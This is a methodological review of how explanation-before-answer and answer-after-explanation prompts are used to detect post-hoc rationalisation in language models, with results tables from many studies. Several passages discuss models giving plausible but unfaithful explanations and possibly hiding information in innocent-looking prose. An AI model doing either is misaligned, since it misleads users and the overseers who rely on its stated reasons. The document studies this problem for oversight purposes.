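# Explanations written before and after an answer: control conditions for detecting post-hoc rationalisation in language models

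## Reasons that produce an answer and reasons written after it

A user who asks a language model a question can also ask for the reasons behind its answer. The free text the model gives in response is called an explanation, or rationale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives fact-checking as a case where users care how the model reached its verdict as well as what the verdict is. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) suggests that overseers could scan explanations for racial bias, deception or power-seeking, provided the explanations are accurate.

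Both uses assume that the stated reasons helped produce the answer. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model instead reaches its answer some other way and then writes reasons that played no part in producing it. The finished explanation can look much the same in either case, so researchers vary the conditions under which the model writes it and compare the results. The simplest variation is to swap the order of the explanation and the answer.

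Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested two models that take both pictures and text, LLaVA and Qwen-VL. They used two versions of the prompt, which differed only in the order in which they asked for the answer and the explanation. One picture showed orange vehicles among the planes at an airport. The question was what the vehicles were for, and the options were (A) police, (B) shuttle, (C) passengers and (D) air traffic. The dataset's answer is D.

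| Model | Explanation, then answer | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | The vehicles are likely shuttles or trucks that carry passengers or luggage to and from the planes. **Answer: B** | **Answer: D.** The vehicles are air traffic controllers, keeping the planes moving safely and efficiently. |
| Qwen-VL | The vehicles look like small utility vehicles for ground crews. They are not police cars, passenger shuttles or part of air traffic control. **Answer: B** | **Answer: B.** The vehicles look like small shuttles or service vehicles that carry luggage, supplies or staff around the airport. |

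LLaVA gave a worse answer when it explained first, while Qwen-VL gave the same answer in either order. Because of how these models produce text, one question can't show that LLaVA's explanation influenced its answer or that Qwen-VL's didn't.

### One token at a time

Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, from left to right. At each step the part of the model that generates text, the decoder, computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. It has no access to text that does not exist yet. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the probability of the whole output is a product of these steps:

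$$p(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Now let some of those tokens make up an explanation $r$ and the rest an answer $a$. If the explanation comes first, the factors for its tokens multiply to $p(r \mid x)$. The factors for the answer's tokens, each of which has the whole explanation behind it, multiply to $p(a \mid x, r)$. This is the explanation-first condition:

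$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

Step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, known as a chain of thought, has this form. If the answer comes first, the same grouping gives the answer-first condition:

$$p(a, r \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, a)$$

The probability of an answer $a$ can depend on whether the model writes its explanation $r$ first or afterwards. The prompt $x$ contains the instruction about order, so it differs between the conditions. In the explanation-first condition, this probability is an average over all the explanations the model might have written, $\sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$. In the answer-first condition, it is $p(a \mid x)$. The chain rule would make these equal if both conditions had the same joint distribution over answers and explanations, but nothing in next-token prediction forces that. The two can differ a little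 or a lot, as they seem to have done for LLaVA in the airport example.

### What the order settles

In the answer-first product, the factor for the answer does not contain the explanation $r$, so deleting or replacing $r$ would leave the answer unchanged. We therefore know without an experiment that an explanation written after an answer cannot have caused that answer, however sensible the explanation sounds.

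The order of text on the page reliably shows the order of writing only when a model decodes from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in whatever order the decoding procedure picks. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) logged when each token became permanent in one such model, LLaDA-8B, on competition mathematics. With room for 512 tokens, the model fixed the answer before the typical token of the reasoning printed above it in 73.9% of responses. An answer printed first can also be written late. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaDA to print the answer at the top. The answer appeared at about step 10 of 256 on their easiest sums and at about step 203 on their hardest, after much of the text below it. Yeom and colleagues note that even the log of permanent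 tokens does not show the order of the computations inside the network.

The explanation-first product gives a much weaker assurance. The factor $p(a \mid x, r)$ allows the answer to depend on the explanation but does not require it to. If $p(a \mid x, r)$ is the same for every explanation the model might have written, then the explanation had no effect on the answer, even though it came first. The model still has the question $x$ as input when it answers, so it can answer without using the explanation. It may even have had a pre-committed answer, one it settled on internally before writing the explanation.

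Qwen-VL's explanation-first output looks like a case of this. The explanation rejects police cars, passenger shuttles and air traffic control, which together cover nearly every option on the list. The model then answered "shuttle", as it also did when it answered first. The explanation therefore seems unlikely to have led to the answer, although on a charitable reading it leaves open a shuttle for ground crews.

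Siegel and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as models improve, because a stronger model can solve more problems without writing anything out. Before chains of thought were in use, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned more generally, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that the claim that a system is interpretable by design needs testing. They cited the precedent of attention, a component that weights parts of the input. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

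### Two kinds of faithfulness

"Faithful", the usual word for an explanation that is true to the model, covers two properties, which Siegel and colleagues name.

An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if a suitable change to it would change the answer or its probability. Only explanations written before the answer can have this property.

*Explanatory faithfulness* means that the explanation correctly describes what led to the answer. An explanation can have this whenever the model wrote it.

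Siegel and colleagues first present the causal property as a requirement added to the explanatory one, but then argue for measuring the two separately. That seems better, since each can occur without the other.

A running example from Siegel and colleagues shows an explanation that is accurate and post hoc. They gave Meta's language model Llama 2 70B a sentence about three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, along with the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny." The model had to say whether the sentence entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label), and then explain its answer. It assigned a probability of 75.0% to neutral and 23.6% to contradiction. When the researchers changed "four horses" to "four *joyous* horses", neutral fell to 4.9% and contradiction rose to 94.4%. The model then explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

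This explanation came after the label and so cannot have caused the label. Yet it mentions the word that changed the label, and we know that the word changed it because nothing else in the prompt was different. The insertion can't show whether the network really went from "joyous" to "not scrawny" on the way to its answer. When an inserted word flipped the model's label on this dataset, the answer-first explanation omitted the word 29.3% of the time. But calling an explanation "post hoc" only describes when it was written and doesn't imply that it is false.

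Conversely, an answer might depend heavily on the preceding text even though that text, read as ordinary English, misdescribes how the model reached the answer. Siegel and colleagues mention two ways this could happen: the model's use of words could drift away from human use, or training pressure could lead it to hide information in innocent-looking prose. Editing such an explanation would change the answer, but the explanation would still mislead a reader.

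Both properties differ from *plausibility*, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how convincing an explanation is to people. They use faithfulness for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In the joyous horses example, the explanation is accurate about the influential word but rather bad as an argument, since a horse can surely be both joyous and thin. For the reverse case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that the judge takes for the model's real grounds. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than an obviously poor one.

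They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanation quality. A rater who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better tests measure the model's behaviour. One example is simulatability, or how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses simulatability on related inputs as its criterion.

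Plausible and faithful explanations can also coincide without the model reporting on itself. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested 62 models and found that explanations imitating human-written ones scored about as well on faithfulness as those from models trained to follow instructions. They suggest that when a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the explanation a person would find plausible may also be the true one. Easy questions with one obvious line of reasoning are therefore a poor choice for experiments on rationalisation.

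### Where the two orders came from

Explaining before answering and explaining afterwards both go back to *e-SNLI*, by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018). They paid crowdworkers to explain each label in an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, labelled for entailment, contradiction or neutrality. They then trained small networks, much simpler than today's language models, to write an explanation either before or after choosing the label.

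In the answer-first arrangement, a classifier chose the label, and a text generator wrote an explanation that began with that label. In the explanation-first arrangement, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test items by hand. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu's thesis, states that the percentages of correct explanations count only items where the label was right.

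| Arrangement | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation-first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation-first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The explanation-first networks were about two points less accurate than the answer-first network, but their explanations were much better. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the order. Camburu and colleagues note that they chose the answer-first network for its label accuracy and the explanation-first networks for how well they predicted the human explanations. The network with the best explanations also had an attention mechanism that the answer-first network lacked, so the fairer comparison is between 34.68% correct explanations for the answer-first network and 49.8% for the explanation-first network without attention. A human grader judged which explanations were correct,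 and those judgements are little evidence of faithfulness in either sense.

In the explanation-first arrangement, the second network never received the sentence pair, so its label came from $p(a \mid r)$ and not from $p(a \mid x, r)$. The label therefore had to depend on the explanation, which is not true of a modern chain of thought. It may still not have depended on the *reasons* in the explanation. A classifier given only the human-written explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time, and explanations for different labels tend to be phrased differently. For example, "just because… doesn't mean…" is common for neutral pairs. The network that generated the explanation could have effectively settled the label through its phrasing.

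### Four conditions

In the given-answer condition, the experimenter chooses the answer, which may not be the model's own, and the model explains it. Liang and colleagues used a version of this to make training data. They gave Qwen-VL 100,000 picture-and-sentence pairs with the correct labels and had it write an explanation for each.

In both the answer-first and given-answer conditions, the explanation comes from $p(r \mid x, a)$, and the conditions differ in whether the model or the experimenter chose $a$. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) runs its answer-first condition by letting the model answer, then sending a second prompt that begins "Explain why you answered with" and fills in that answer. Filling in a different answer would turn this into the given-answer condition, though the prompt would then contain a false statement,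 which may matter.

In the answer-blind condition, no answer appears in the context when the model writes the explanation or when the experimenter scores the probability of the explanation's words. In the table, $a^*$ is an answer the experimenter chose.

| Condition | Who fixes the answer, and when | Source of the explanation | Question it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-first | The model, after the explanation | $p(r \mid x)$, followed by an answer from $p(a \mid x, r)$ | Does the answer depend on what the explanation says? |
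| Answer-first | The model, before the explanation | $p(r \mid x, a)$, with $a$ from $p(a \mid x)$ | What does the model answer without written reasons, and do its later reasons describe what moved it? |
| Given-answer | The experimenter, before the explanation | $p(r \mid x, a^*)$ | Can the model argue as well for an answer it did not reach? |
| Answer-blind | Nobody, as far as the explanation is concerned | $p(r \mid x)$, for writing or for scoring | How much of the explanation's wording depends on having an answer in view? |

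## Running the order swap and reading its result

In the order swap, a model answers the same questions in the explanation-first and answer-first conditions, and researchers compare the answers. The test needs only prompts and outputs, so it works even on a model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. The hard parts are making the two runs differ only in order and interpreting matching answers.

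### Setting up the two runs

Both prompts should ask for the same things in the same words. Liang and colleagues did this by asking for the explanation and the answer in two labelled fields and swapping the fields. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, ended each multiple-choice question with a sentence asking either for the correct option and then the logic, or for the logic and then the option. Storing each output with the exact prompt that produced it helps to catch labelling errors. Xie's printed case studies have the two closing sentences under each other's headings, so the "answer-first prompt" is the one that asks for the reasoning first. The outputs are under the right headings, but the same mistake in a results file would reverse the finding.

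Everything except the order stays the same in both conditions, including the questions, the model version, the token limit and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. If the prompt contains worked examples, both conditions need the same ones, with the explanation and answer ordered to match the condition. The prompts control only the visible text, so a model that does hidden reasoning before it answers, or that was trained to respond in one order, needs separate treatment.

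A comparison can suggest an order effect without meeting these conditions. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt containing instructions to analyse the situation in four steps, the model was right in all 20 trials. Jo then used an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, which included the same four steps but added an instruction to lead with specifics. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One output opened with "Short answer: Walk." followed by an analysis that correctly noted the need for the car. Jo attributes the errors to the conclusion-first order, and that output makes the explanation plausible. But the long prompt also changed the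 persona, the style rules and the amount of text, and changing the profile alone moved the score by 30 percentage points.

A third run, in which the model gives only an answer, is also useful. The answer-first run is not quite a substitute, because its prompt already asks for an explanation, and that request can affect the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) compares answer-first prompts that ask for a justification, a confidence statement or a summary after the answer. The three models tested did best when asked for a justification and worst when asked for a summary, even though they answered before writing any of that text.

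### Agreement and its baseline

Let $a_i^{\mathrm{EF}}$ and $a_i^{\mathrm{AF}}$ be the model's answers to question $i$ in the explanation-first and answer-first conditions. Cross-order agreement is the share of the $N$ questions on which they match:

$$A_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{\mathrm{EF}} = a_i^{\mathrm{AF}}\right]$$

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Xie proposed this measure under the name "Reasoning Order as Benchmark", and Liang and colleagues use the same formula as a consistency score.

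Comparing accuracy in the two orders is not enough. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Xie found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.5% answer-first and 72.4% explanation-first, but its answers in the two orders matched on only 87.0% of questions. The gains and losses from the changed answers nearly cancelled out.

Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a model does not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice in the same order. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model ten times with an answer-first prompt, and counted the question as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1.0. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% and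 94%. Accuracy barely reflected this inconsistency. The base version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on only 11% of questions at temperature 1.0, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across the ten runs was just 0.6 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely token, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models under settings that should have made them deterministic. They measured agreement on the raw text separately from agreement on the extracted answer, which is what matters for an order swap. Willison (2025) relays an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, which makes the output vary too. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation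 is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers with probabilities in that middle range are therefore the most likely to flip.

So each order needs at least two runs. For a single question, let $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ be the probabilities that the model gives answer $a$ in the explanation-first and answer-first conditions. Two independent explanation-first runs match with probability $\sum_a p(a)^2$, two answer-first runs with probability $\sum_a q(a)^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum_a p(a)q(a)$. Simple algebra then gives

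$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_a p(a)^2 + \sum_a q(a)^2\right) - \sum_a p(a)\,q(a) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl(p(a)-q(a)\bigr)^2$$

The left side is the average of the two same-order agreement figures minus the cross-order agreement. The right side is zero when the order makes no difference to the answer probabilities and positive otherwise, so the difference on the left is the order effect.

If a model splits 70/30 between two options in both orders, any two runs will match 58% of the time, so a cross-order agreement of 58% would indicate no order effect. The baselines for the two orders are averaged because using only one can be misleading. Suppose the model always picks A when it explains first but picks A only 60% of the time when it answers first. Cross-order agreement is then 60%, which is higher than the answer-first baseline of 52% despite the clear order effect, but lower than the average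 baseline of 76%. With real data, a significance test is still needed to decide whether a shortfall from the average baseline exceeds chance.

Reversing the order also changes the wording of the prompt, and even trivial rewording can change a model's output. Repeat runs do not capture this effect. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt was identical and 57% when the input changed slightly. Those figures count any difference in the text, so they overstate how often an answer would change. A better check is to reword the prompt while keeping the order.

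Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, give figures for both reordering and rewording the prompt. In their task, a model is given a picture and three statements, and the picture supports exactly one of them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, moving the answer ahead of the explanation changed 39 of 500 answers. Two answer-first prompts that asked for differently organised explanations produced different answers in only three cases. Rewording therefore seems to explain little of the order effect.

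Explaining first also made the model less accurate on this task. Answering first lowered the error rate from 9.2% to 5.0%. It corrected 29 errors, introduced eight, and twice replaced one wrong answer with another. If the new order had changed answers at random, about half of the 31 wrong answers that changed should have become the other wrong option, not just two.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of an order swap. They had three models play imagined residents and answer a survey on affordable housing in answer-only, answer-first and explanation-first versions. Each percentage below is the share of 360 choices that matched the answer-only version.

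| Model | Answer-first | Explanation-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The right-hand column alone overstates the effect of explaining first, because some choices already differed when the choice came first. For Phi-4, the share that differed rose from 20.6% to 29.7%, an increase of only about nine percentage points. For Gemma, the increase was about 34 points. Some of Phi-4's baseline may be carry-over, since one session covered several questions and an explanation of one choice could still be in the context for the next.

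In the explanation-first condition, 15.3% of Phi-4's choices became less supportive of the housing and 14.4% became more supportive, so its mean score hardly moved. The mean doesn't show these changes, though noise would also produce symmetrical movement. Gemma's mean fell by 0.356 on a four-point scale, which noise can't easily explain.

### What a disagreement shows

If cross-order agreement is clearly below its baseline, writing the explanation first changed some of the answers. This could have happened in three ways. The content of the explanation may have led the model to a different answer. The extra tokens, regardless of their content, may have changed the answer by giving the model more computation before it had to respond. Or the format may have had an effect, for example by making the model more likely to pick a particular label.

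*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an early attempt to separate these possibilities. The experiment compared ordinary chains of thought with two variants, one that put the same kind of reasoning after the answer and one that replaced the reasoning with a row of dots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

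| Task | Answer only | Answer, then reasoning | Dots, then answer | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 59.5 | 63.0 | 61.6 | 85.8 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 99.6 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 77.5 |

Accuracy improved little when the reasoning came after the answer, and on the last-letters task it dropped to zero. Wei and colleagues conclude that the reasoning does more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. On the coin task, accuracy differed by 49.4 percentage points between the two orders. Since accuracy can change only if answers change, at least about half of the answers must have differed.

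The result with dots is evidence against the idea that extra computation explains the gain. The control is incomplete, though, because Wei and colleagues matched the number of dots to the length of the equation needed for the problem, which is usually much shorter than a written chain of thought. These averages also can't show whether any individual chain correctly described how the model reached its answer.

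Explaining first does not always improve accuracy. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared the two orders with four models on three datasets, at temperature zero. Explaining first helped text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, on all three datasets. It helped InstructGPT on both question-answering sets but cut its accuracy on e-SNLI to 41.8%, against 59.4% when the label came first. Xie gives an example of how this can happen. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude said that vampires aren't real when it answered first, but worked through vampire folklore when it reasoned first. An explanation that leads a model to a wrong answer has still influenced that answer, so an explanation can be causally faithful and still reduce accuracy.

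Ye and Durrett also examined the explanations themselves. They had built one dataset from simple invented passages, with questions such as who hangs out with a student, so they could check by rule whether each explanation was factual (true to the passage) and consistent (implied the model's answer).

| Model | Order | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
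| OPT | Explanation-first | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| OPT | Answer-first | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3 | Explanation-first | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3 | Answer-first | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | Explanation-first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT | Answer-first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Explanation-first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer-first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

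With every model, the answer-first explanations were consistent with the answer more often and with the passage less often. We would expect this if a model writes towards an answer it can already see, distorting the facts where necessary. When the explanation came first, InstructGPT gave an answer that did not follow from it in 35.2% of cases. The content of those explanations evidently did not determine the answer, at least not by any logic a reader would see in it. InstructGPT's accuracy in the two orders, 58.4% and 54.8%, does not reveal this problem. The figures come from one set of worked examples per setting, so small differences between rows mean little.

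### What agreement leaves open

If cross-order agreement is as high as the baseline, the model may have settled its answer before writing anything, so that the explanation had no effect on the answer. It may also have reasoned soundly in writing and reached an answer it could have reached without writing. Similarly, a pupil can multiply 12 by 12 in her head or on paper and get 144 either way, but if she works on paper, a slip there can still make her answer wrong.

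The swap can't distinguish these cases, because the explanation-first probability of an answer is an average over all the explanations the model might have written. That average can match the answer-first probability even if $p(a \mid x, r)$ varies greatly between explanations $r$. To find out whether it varies, the experimenter has to alter the explanation itself.

Easy questions also push agreement up. If a model is correct on a share $\alpha$ of questions in one order and $\beta$ in the other, it must be correct in both on at least $\alpha + \beta - 1$ of them. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.8% in each order, which guarantees agreement of at least 77.6%, and the actual agreement was 90.2%. Xie found that agreement usually correlates strongly with accuracy across four models and treats it as a sign of reliability, but part of that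 correlation follows from this minimum.

A prompt that asks for the answer first may not make the model generate it first. Yu and colleagues found that left-to-right models lost accuracy when they had to answer first, while masked diffusion models kept theirs. A diffusion model can put the answer at the top of its output but fill it in late, so its stable accuracy does not show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

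If moving the explanation after the answer doesn't change the answer, the explanation probably did nothing, whereas a large difference shows that it did something. Wei and colleagues' experiment relies on this second inference, since putting LaMDA's chains of thought before the answer raised its accuracy on the coin task from guessing to almost perfect. Liang and colleagues instead read high agreement between the two orders as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that if explanations reflect the underlying reasoning, the order should have little effect on the answer, and that large discrepancies indicate that the explanations are not causally grounded in the decision. By that rule, LaMDA's chains of thought on the coin task would count as badly unfaithful, even though they improved its accuracy.

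Liang and colleagues' data offer a test of both readings. In labelling picture-and-sentence pairs, Qwen-VL had an F1 score of 79.2 for "contradiction" when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. (F1 combines the share of true contradictions that the model identified with the share of its "contradiction" labels that were right.) Its answers in the two orders agreed on 58.1% of the 5,720 pairs. Liang and colleagues treat this low agreement as evidence against the explanations, but something about writing them first evidently improved the labels.

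They report no same-order runs, so we can't say how much of the 41.9% disagreement is noise. But noise is a poor explanation for a 27-point difference in F1 over thousands of items, given how little accuracy changed between Pinhanez and colleagues' repeat runs. It is unclear whether the content of the explanations caused the difference or the format made Qwen-VL more likely to output "contradiction". LLaVA's score on the same label instead fell from 75.6 when it answered first to 62.4 when it explained first. This is also consistent with the causal reading, if explaining first made LLaVA's answers worse.

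LLaVA shows the opposite pattern on Winoground, a test of matching captions to pictures. In one subtask the model saw a caption and two pictures, and the second picture was always correct. LLaVA's answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time, and its accuracy was 0.8% in both, compared with 50% for guessing. When the first picture was always correct, LLaVA scored about 95%, so it almost always chose the first picture regardless of the caption. An explanation that cited what the pictures showed would have been a rationalisation in either order. Liang and colleagues recognise that these predictions are "stable but consistently biased", which is hard to reconcile with treating stability as a sign of faithfulness.

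The causal reading is correct in this case, but applying it to every agreement would go too far. On the easier questions in A-OKVQA, the dataset with the airport picture, Qwen-VL scored 86.2% when it explained first and 87.8% when it answered first, with 91.5% agreement between the two orders. Its explanations there may have had no effect on its answers, or they may have been sound reasoning on questions it could also answer directly.

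Part of Liang and colleagues' reading holds if we specify which explanation it concerns. Suppose a model answers B and then writes a derivation of B, but reaches A whenever it writes the derivation first. The derivation written after B is then unlikely to describe steps the model had already taken, so the disagreement is evidence against the explanatory faithfulness of the answer-first text. It is also evidence that the explanation-first text affected the answer. A single consistency score covers both texts, so it can't separate these two conclusions.

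Training can raise the score without improving the explanations. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on examples that paired the same explanation with the same answer in both orders, which directly rewards giving the same answer either way. Agreement on contradiction items then rose from 58.1% to 93.5% for Qwen-VL and from 63.5% to 92.4% for LLaVA. But after this training, LLaVA chose air traffic control for the orange airport vehicles in both orders, while its answer-first explanation described vehicles that transport passengers.

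### Missing answers that look like order effects

An order swap compares answers that a program extracts from the output, and extraction can fail more often in one order. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, explanation-first outputs were noisier. Qwen-VL wrapped its output in code markers, declined to choose an option, or wrote a new caption instead of picking one. Answer-first outputs were usually cleaner, although LLaVA sometimes produced long or repetitive text. If the program scores every unreadable output as wrong, explaining first will seem to make the model worse. The contradiction result is more credible because explaining first did better there, even though this problem would have lowered its score.

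A token limit has a similar effect, because only the explanation-first condition puts a long text before the answer. Hoque and Hossain checked this with InternVL2-8B, the only setting for which they had kept the full outputs. When the model explained first, 16 of 500 outputs (3.2%) ended before it gave an answer, compared with none when it answered first.

Hoque and Hossain conclude that missing answers do not drive the order effect, since excluding them only lowers the explanation-first error rate from 9.8% to 9.3%. But the answer-first error rate was 8.4%, so the original gap was only 1.4 percentage points, and the exclusion removes about a third of it if the answer-first rate stays the same. The much larger gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has not been checked in the same way. A model can also skip the explanation. When Hoque and Hossain asked InternVL2-8B to answer and then go through a checklist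 of visual details, 90.2% of its outputs contained only an answer, which would have left an experiment on explanations with almost nothing to examine.

Dropping failed outputs from the analysis can create a different problem, as *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and quote the passages that supported the label, in either order. They state in their summary that the order does not matter, but their detailed results include significant differences for GPT-4 on three of the five datasets and none for Gemini.

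| Dataset | GPT-4, quotes first | GPT-4, label first | Gemini, quotes first | Gemini, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 86.1% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 83.3% | 87.0% | 84.1% | 83.7% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 78.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 80.9% |

GPT-4 did better on all three datasets when it gave the label first. The HealthFC result needs care, however, because GPT-4 failed to return a valid quotation for 15.3% of the 300 items in the quotes-first condition. The counts of right and wrong labels add up to only 254, so the accuracy figure leaves those failures out. The label-first figure of 83.5% does not correspond to a whole number out of 300, so that condition seems to have lost items too, and not necessarily the same ones. On a fourth dataset, of long medical articles, the quotes-first failure rate was 40.3%. Elbakian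 and Carton also used temperatures of 0.7 for GPT-4 and 1.0 for Gemini and report no same-order baseline. Their data support a modest effect of order on accuracy better than they support no effect.

Exclusions can change the mix of questions that remain as well as their number. In another part of their survey study, Cai and colleagues found that Mistral 7B completed all the required versions for only 29 of 180 matched sets. All 29 described a Democrat, so they could no longer compare parties.

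These failures are easy to catch. The experimenter can compare a few dozen outputs from each order with the answers the program extracted, and raise the token limit until explanation-first outputs rarely reach it. If an answer-first output reverses itself during the explanation, the program should take the answer at the top. The results should include each order's share of missing answers. Cross-order agreement then has a range. The upper end counts every missing answer as a match, and the lower end counts every one as a mismatch. For InternVL2-8B, the 16 missing answers would make that range 3.2 percentage points wide, more than twice the difference in accuracy between the two orders.

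## When the two orders are not comparable

An order swap is meant to compare a model with itself, but if researchers train one model to explain first and another to answer first, they are comparing two models. If a model reasons in private before it replies, or doesn't write from left to right, some of its reasoning or explanation may come before the answer even in the answer-first run. These problems can create a difference between the runs or hide one, even when every output is readable.

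### Separate training for each order

Early work on explanations often trained a separate model for each order. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) did so with T5, a language model small by today's standards (220 million parameters). It used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions with human-written explanations.

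Their explanation-first design was a pipeline of two copies of T5, arranged like Camburu and colleagues' explanation-first networks. The first copy was trained on human explanations without being given the correct answer. The second received only the explanation and, for CoS-E, the list of options. Such pipelines had a reputation for being "faithful by construction", because the answer can only come from the explanation. The answer-first design was a joint model, a single copy of T5 trained to write the answer and then the explanation.

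Wiegreffe and colleagues then fed explanations from different sources to the pipeline's second copy, which had learned to answer from human explanations. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Dataset | Human explanations | Pipeline (explanation-first) | Joint model (answer-first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 89.11 | 90.52 |
| CoS-E v1.0 (three options) | 84.84 | 53.47 | 62.00 |
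| CoS-E v1.11 (five options) | 68.63 | 45.45 | 53.15 |

The joint model's explanations pointed to the correct answer more often on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend on the answer as well as the question. The pipeline's first copy has to work out an answer implicitly to explain it, but it isn't trained to choose the right one. Its mistakes then carry over to the second copy. The gap is small on e-SNLI, possibly because that dataset has about 549,000 training examples, compared with 7,610 for CoS-E v1.0.

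Another weakness of the pipeline is that the second copy never sees the question. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, which is less useful in place of the question than alongside it. When Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a copy of T5 on both the question and the human explanation, accuracy rose from 84.84% to 90.42% on CoS-E v1.0 and from 68.63% to 80.84% on v1.11. So hiding the question forced the answer to depend on the explanation, but also withheld information needed to answer correctly.

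The joint model, unlike the pipeline's explainer, had learned from correct answers, so the gap between 53.47% and 62.00% should not be attributed to order. A fairer comparison would need a single model that learned from both answers and explanations but wrote the explanation first.

The measure also gives higher scores to explanations that restate an answer. For the hamburger question, the joint model answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". A reader can easily recover the answer from this explanation, but it gives no reason for the answer. The joint model's explanations were not good in absolute terms either. On CoS-E v1.0, compared with a predictor that saw only the question, one that also saw a human explanation was 21.26 points more accurate, but one that saw the joint model's explanation was 6.21 points less accurate, and one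 that saw the pipeline's was 12.11 points less accurate.

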